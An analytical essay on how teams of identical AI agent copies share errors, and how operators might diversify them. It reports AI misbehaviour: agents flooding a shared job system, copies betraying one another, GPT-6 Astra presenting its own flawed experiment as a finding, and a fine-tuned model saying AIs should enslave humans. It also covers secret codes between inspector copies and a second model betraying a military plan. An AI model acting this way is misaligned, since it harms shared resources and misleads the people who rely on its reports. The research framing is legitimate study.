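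Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. The controversy is about two mathematicians who were working on related problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their unpublished work. The company considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out.

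The second project started from a known proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running on one internal research model wrote a version of the proof in Lean in 11 days. They worked from a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could see what was ready to prove. The researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

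In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without the map or the researcher. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They began with 47 smaller results that the first team had proved, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

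The third project was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days to put it into Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents started with a plan of the whole proof. The agents may have run on more than one model, so the project is weaker evidence about copies than the other two.

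The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, said Anthropic's result showed what formalization can now do but showed nothing about mathematics. His team and Axiom's both started from published proofs, while the Navier–Stokes agents had none to follow. But Axiom's project also produced a new result in group theory, and its proof avoided a faulty published argument by taking a different route.

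### What a proof checker makes possible

The final Fermat proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which rest on earlier ones. If copies had written them without a checker, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unnoticed mistake in each, about 30 theorems would be wrong, and the chance of no mistakes would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a faulty proof when an agent submits it, so mistakes do not accumulate as unexamined judgments did in the Iraq estimate.

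The checker helps people too. Axiom's project found many small errors and 34 noteworthy problems in the published classification proof, the most substantial in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the classification proof over several decades, and these problems remained despite their varied habits of thought.

However, Lean checks only that a proof follows from its definitions. If every copy wrote the same faulty definition, the team might produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Anthropic guarded against this by using a separate program to compare the team's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with one the team had not written, from Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean.

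A clear measure of success also doesn't guarantee that any copy will have the right idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to train known faults, such as deceiving or flattering users, out of other models, and standard tests scored the results. The best of their methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Those agents could also measure their results, and had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to do so, but their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains.

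### How teams of agents failed

The first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. The shared map fixed this. Martin reports that when 100 agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. Human project managers would recognize both failures, and neither depended on the copies sharing a blind spot.

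Sameness was more of a problem when a team of Anthropic agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents moved on to compiling the core of the Linux operating system, a single large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the extra agents added almost nothing.

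Better organization can help without changing the model. The software company Cursor had an old and a new design of agent team each rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the new design passed 80 percent of a hidden set of tests in four hours. The old one went out of control, and Cursor paused it within two hours.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases in which copies made the same choice when different choices would have been better. Of 30 agents that started a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their branch (a separate working version of the code) the same name. In another case, agents were asked to create something impressive. Although they could talk to one another, over half built one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar difficulties.

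In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity for jobs. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. The tactic would have been fairly harmless if only one agent had used it. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Identical reasoning could in principle have led them all to cooperate, but here it produced the worst joint result.

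These copies had nearly identical instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more. Even so, the experiments weaken the idea that copies can easily pool what they know. When groups of four agents discussed hidden-profile problems, those running Claude Mythos 5 chose the best option about 85 percent of the time, and those running other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The weaker groups did about as badly as Stasser and Titus's students, although copies could easily have pasted every fact into the discussion.

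### Work that a computer can't check

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them by the standards it applies to staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones.

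The following month, six models took the test, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Epoch tested models one at a time, but these habits would be worse in a team of identical copies. A thousand first attempts at a research plan would probably share many of the same borrowed ideas. If an employee then offered a better plan, a copy acting as judge might reject it.

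Some failures came from misunderstanding what a task was for. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because the error was in how GPT-6 Astra interpreted the figures.

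Longer office projects have a similar problem. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models work through thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks, and no model met even half the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* traces some failures to misreading company policy, and finds the same misreadings in agents from different developers. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in such gaps. If its finding is right, dividing a project among more agents would repeat the misreading in every part.

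*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest experiment with AI researchers, in which agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code behind them, but they produced few new ideas, and *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) adds that they still needed human guidance. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so a moderate mixture of models was not enough to make the work original.

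### Where strategic tasks fall

A strategic plan usually contains both kinds of work. A team planning a cyberattack can try its methods on a copy of the target's software, and a team planning a supply route can simulate traffic and breakdowns. Copies already do well at some of this. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, they found 266 that a separate arbiter agent accepted as new and valid. Agents that worked alone on assigned sections found 21, using about a quarter as much text. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so giving copies different places to look led to different results.

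Other parts of a plan are tested late or only once. An alliance may hold for years before a crisis strains it, and a surprise attack can't be repeated to see what went wrong. Suppose a plan depends on ten parts that copies can test and two judgments that they can't. Each part has an 80 percent chance of being right at first, and each judgment has a 70 percent chance. The whole plan then has about a 5 percent chance of working. If thousands of copies test the ten parts until each is 99 percent reliable, the chance rises to 44 percent. Further testing can't raise it above 49 percent, which is the chance that both judgments are right.

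Copies could look for plans that depend on fewer such judgments. A team that can design better machines or find more software flaws than its opponents may not need to predict them so well. Simulating the opponent is less promising, because the simulated opponent will do only what the copies think of. For example, if no copy considers a mass invasion, even a million simulated wars won't include one.

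An opponent can also hide or falsify feedback. Anthropic tested this by having a model choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which followed a fixed script and lied some of the time. Nobody warned the model, but the reports overlapped, so it could have caught the liar by noticing contradictions. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time even when the scout lied often, while the accuracy of two smaller Claude models fell to 62 percent.

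A real opponent could adapt its lie to whatever test the copies use. For example, a company that detects an intruder in its network can leave decoy files for the intruder to steal. Every copy in the attacking team could then wrongly confirm that the theft had worked.

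## Making copies differ without dividing their aims

A team member who reasoned differently might have asked why the stolen files were so easy to find. But the similarity that makes copies vulnerable to such tricks also makes them easy to coordinate, so an operator who adds variety may make them less united.

Human organizations face the same choice. Page observes that colleagues who see a problem the same way communicate more easily and develop better methods together, but if one of them gets stuck, they all do. *Culture Clash*, an economic theory of company culture, concludes that shared beliefs and values lead to more delegation, less monitoring and faster coordination, but also to less experimentation and less information gathering. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that AI agents may likewise excel when everyone has to choose the same action and struggle when they would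 do better by choosing differently.

### Five ways to add variety

An operator can make copies differ in five main ways. Broadly, the ways that change reasoning most also put shared aims at most risk.

Giving copies different random seeds changes them the least. It leaves their weights and instructions the same, so it can't change what they are trying to do, and in the earlier experiments it hardly changed their typical mistakes. Different seeds are useful when copies need to act differently. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a limited resource. Suppose 100 agents can each request a job from a system with room for 50. If each flips a fair coin, about 50 will make a request, and more than 60 will do so less than one time in 50. If they all reason the same way from the same records, all 100 may make a request.

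Different roles and prompts do a little more to make copies differ. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, propose having one copy analyze a social crisis as an economist and another as a political theorist. They think this can bring the benefits of a varied group without a second model. They also argue that a model told to criticize its own reasoning will generally share the gaps left by its training. Both claims can be true, because a role can bring out knowledge the model would not otherwise have used but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

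A role can also introduce a goal. Page warns that people who feel they must represent their own group may lose track of the organization's goals. A copy told to speak for the navy might likewise argue for more ships instead of looking for the best plan. The operator can correct this by rewriting the instructions.

Giving copies different evidence and tools can change both what they know and how they work. A copy with a simulator can test a plan, while a copy with an archive can only compare it with past campaigns. The copies start with the same aims, but their aims may diverge if they work apart for months. Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that when the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart too.

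Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can remove a bias that every copy of the original shares. An operator might train one version on the history of military deception and another on supply problems. The same training could also change a version's aims, because those depend on the weights too.

Training models separately allows the greatest differences between them. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different designs and training data to make much less correlated errors. In results so far, however, different models have shared most of the error that copies share. Separately trained models also have no common source of aims, unless their developers trained them toward the same ones. An operator who mixes models from different companies therefore takes a real risk of dividing their aims for a moderate gain in variety.

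### The same goal by different methods

In principle, a group can vary its methods without varying its goals. In *The Difference* (2007), Page separates fundamental preferences, which concern outcomes, from instrumental preferences, which concern the means to reach them. Two generals who both want to hold a city may disagree about whether to fortify the river or attack across it, and that disagreement can help them find a better plan. If one of them would rather surrender the city to save its inhabitants, a better plan for holding it won't settle the dispute. Hong and Page's theorem does not cover disagreements about goals, because all its solvers are looking for the same best solution.

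Page also explains why differences in skills are hard to separate from differences in goals. People acquire skills that serve what they care about, so a group with varied goals tends to have varied skills. He concludes that differences in fundamental preferences do direct harm but can bring indirect benefits. For example, the general who cares most about the inhabitants may be the only one who has studied the evacuation routes.

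An operator can imitate some of this by giving copies opposing assignments within a shared aim, as OpenAI did with its agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents didn't need to prefer either answer, but someone had to think of both possibilities before assigning them.

Varying the weights is harder. Hanson describes Shulman as assuming that a mind's values would fit in a small file that every member of a group could share while the rest of the mind varied. Hanson doubts that values separate so easily from the rest of a large mind, and he expects that detecting and removing differences in values would take a lot of resources.

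An experiment with language models supports his doubt. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The change did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class.

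The experiment shows that narrow training can change a model's apparent values, but its training material depicted an assistant harming its users. Training on military history might have no such effect. An operator would still have to test every new version, whereas testing one template covers all its copies.

### Disagreement in human teams

Researchers have tried to distinguish useful disagreement from harmful disagreement in human teams. Yuan, Yin and Sun's *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* combined 268 samples of teams and measured how strongly each of four kinds of conflict correlated with team performance. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance fell in exact proportion as conflict rose, and 0 would mean no overall relationship. The last column gives the range that should contain the true correlation in about 80 percent of settings.

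| Kind of conflict | Subject of the disagreement | Average correlation | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The content and goals of the work | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Relationship | Personal differences | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| Process | How to do the work and who does what | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status | Members' standing in the team | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

Disagreement about the task does the least harm on average, and in some settings it is associated with better performance. Earlier reviews put its average correlation with performance at −0.23 in 2003 and −0.01 in 2012, so the small negative figure may change again. *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, an article from UIC Business, where Yuan works, goes too far if its title is meant to include task conflict. But the research gives little support to the idea that teams generally do better when they argue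 more.

These correlations also can't show that conflict causes poor performance, since failing teams may argue more. The link between task conflict and poor performance was weaker in studies that measured the two at different times, and in those that didn't rely on members to rate their own team. Yuan and colleagues also define task conflict as disagreement about both content and goals, so the average doesn't show how teams perform when they share a goal and disagree only about methods.

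Task conflict did more harm where it was more closely tied to personal conflict. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) had found the same pattern in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, where task conflict also looked better in top management teams and in studies that measured decision quality. A strategic planning group is more like those settings than like a production line, where Yuan and colleagues found a stronger negative link.

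Singer and Garzino Demo think that AI teams can avoid personal conflict, because differences in design or training do not create friction between models. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families into games that required a group decision. In one game, the agents had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes, and each agent could message two others per round. No agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

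The agents split into factions by model family when labels showed which family each belonged to, but formed no factions without labels. Groups with visible labels took 30 percent more rounds on average than groups without them, and succeeded 81 percent of the time rather than 96 percent. Factions still formed around the labels when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled them so that they no longer matched the models, or replaced the family names with colors.

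The result partly supports Singer and Garzino Demo, since the differences between the models did not divide the groups on their own. It also suggests that hiding the labels is an easy remedy. These agents already had a common goal, though, and hiding labels would not help a team whose members had different goals.

### Would capable copies diversify themselves?

Copies capable of planning a campaign could presumably read the research on shared errors and act on it. They could easily vary their own instructions, pay to use a rival's model, or hire people. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI agents can explore, with little effort, alternatives that would take human researchers years. Shulman describes a more ambitious method for emulations, which involves training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best to build the next generation. On this view,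 copies start out uniform, but a capable group would diversify whenever the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

One objection is that the copies could not see where they needed variety. KataGo was confident of winning even as it lost its ring, so it would have had no reason to ask for help. Shulman's method might not reveal the gap either. If the copies write the tests, they will test for strengths they already know to look for, and a version that avoids their blind spot may score no better than the others. Keeping only the best performers would also reduce the variety that the different training produced.

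But a group can know that it probably has blind spots without knowing what they are. Page notes that universities periodically invite outside scholars to review their departments. The visitors are probably no more capable than the people they review, but they see the department differently. Copies could similarly make it a rule to submit every irreversible decision to an outside model, however confident they felt. The objection is stronger once the outside model has answered, because the copies must decide whether to believe it, and judges tend to favor answers like their own. The copies may also have no time to ask in a fast-moving conflict.

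Another objection is that real diversity would bring back the bargaining and mistrust found in human organizations. The remedies could become elaborate. Shulman, for example, proposes enforcing treaties between groups of emulations through joint inspection teams, with members from each group. Any member could warn the outside world of cheating. Messages would be short and public to prevent secret codes, and the inspectors would regularly be reset to a saved state so that they couldn't use what they had learned against the country they had inspected.

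Hanson thinks most of the gains Shulman expects from shared values can be had more easily through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its copies' lives before they existed. If he is right, a group of copies could take in members with other aims and still function well. But it would then coordinate much as companies and alliances do, and lose part of the advantage that Bostrom and Shulman expected copies to have over people.

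### Ten places for a different model

Suppose an operator has 100 copies planning a military operation and replaces ten of them with a different model of equal ability. The team has to estimate the size of the enemy's reserves. Assume that errors have a correlation of 0.80 within each model and 0.42 between the two, the figures Chen found for repeated answers and for models of similar accuracy. If a single estimate has an expected squared error of 100, the team's error depends on how it combines the estimates:

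| Team | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 100 copies of one model | 80 |
| 90 and 10, every estimate counts equally | 73 |
| 50 and 50, every estimate counts equally | 61 |
| 90 and 10, each model's average counts for half | 62 |

Ten of the 100 places are enough to get nearly all the benefit of an equal split if those ten have half the influence. In a majority vote they would have very little influence, because they could win only if at least 41 of the 90 copies already agreed with them.

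The operator might instead let the ten demand a check on any assumption they doubt. Suppose the plans contain 1,000 assumptions, and the copies have got 50 of them wrong without noticing. The other model objects to 20 of those and, mistakenly, to 40 sound ones. If the team can check each objection, for example by sending a drone to look at a bridge, it corrects 20 errors with 60 checks. If it can't check them and drops every disputed assumption, it loses two sound ones for each error it avoids. That is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong assumption does more than twice as much harm as giving up a sound one.

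The 90 copies may also resist the objections. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when nobody had a group label, and 16.7 percent of the time when the labels put the majority in the model's own group. They adopted it even more often, 21.4 percent of the time, when a participant from another group gave the right answer. These are averages over three kinds of label, only one of which was the model family. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the group effects.

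The operator could reduce this risk by having an ordinary program collect the objections and order the checks without telling the copies who objected. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the system managing the agents knows which model each one runs on but the agents do not.

Hiding the labels doesn't protect the plan if the second model has different aims. Suppose the operation has a 70 percent chance of success, and the second model's advice would raise it to 78 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that the second model would ruin the operation by revealing it, the overall chance of success is still about 74 percent. If the chance of betrayal is above about 10 percent, the team does better without the advice. Using the second model in one place instead of ten might not make betrayal much less likely, because its copies would probably share the same aims.

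The operator could show the second model only part of the plan, or delete each of its sessions after it had advised, as Shulman's resets would do with inspectors. Both precautions limit the advice it can give. An adviser shown only the river crossing can't point out that the attack should be somewhere else, and one whose sessions are deleted can't notice that the planners keep making the same mistake.
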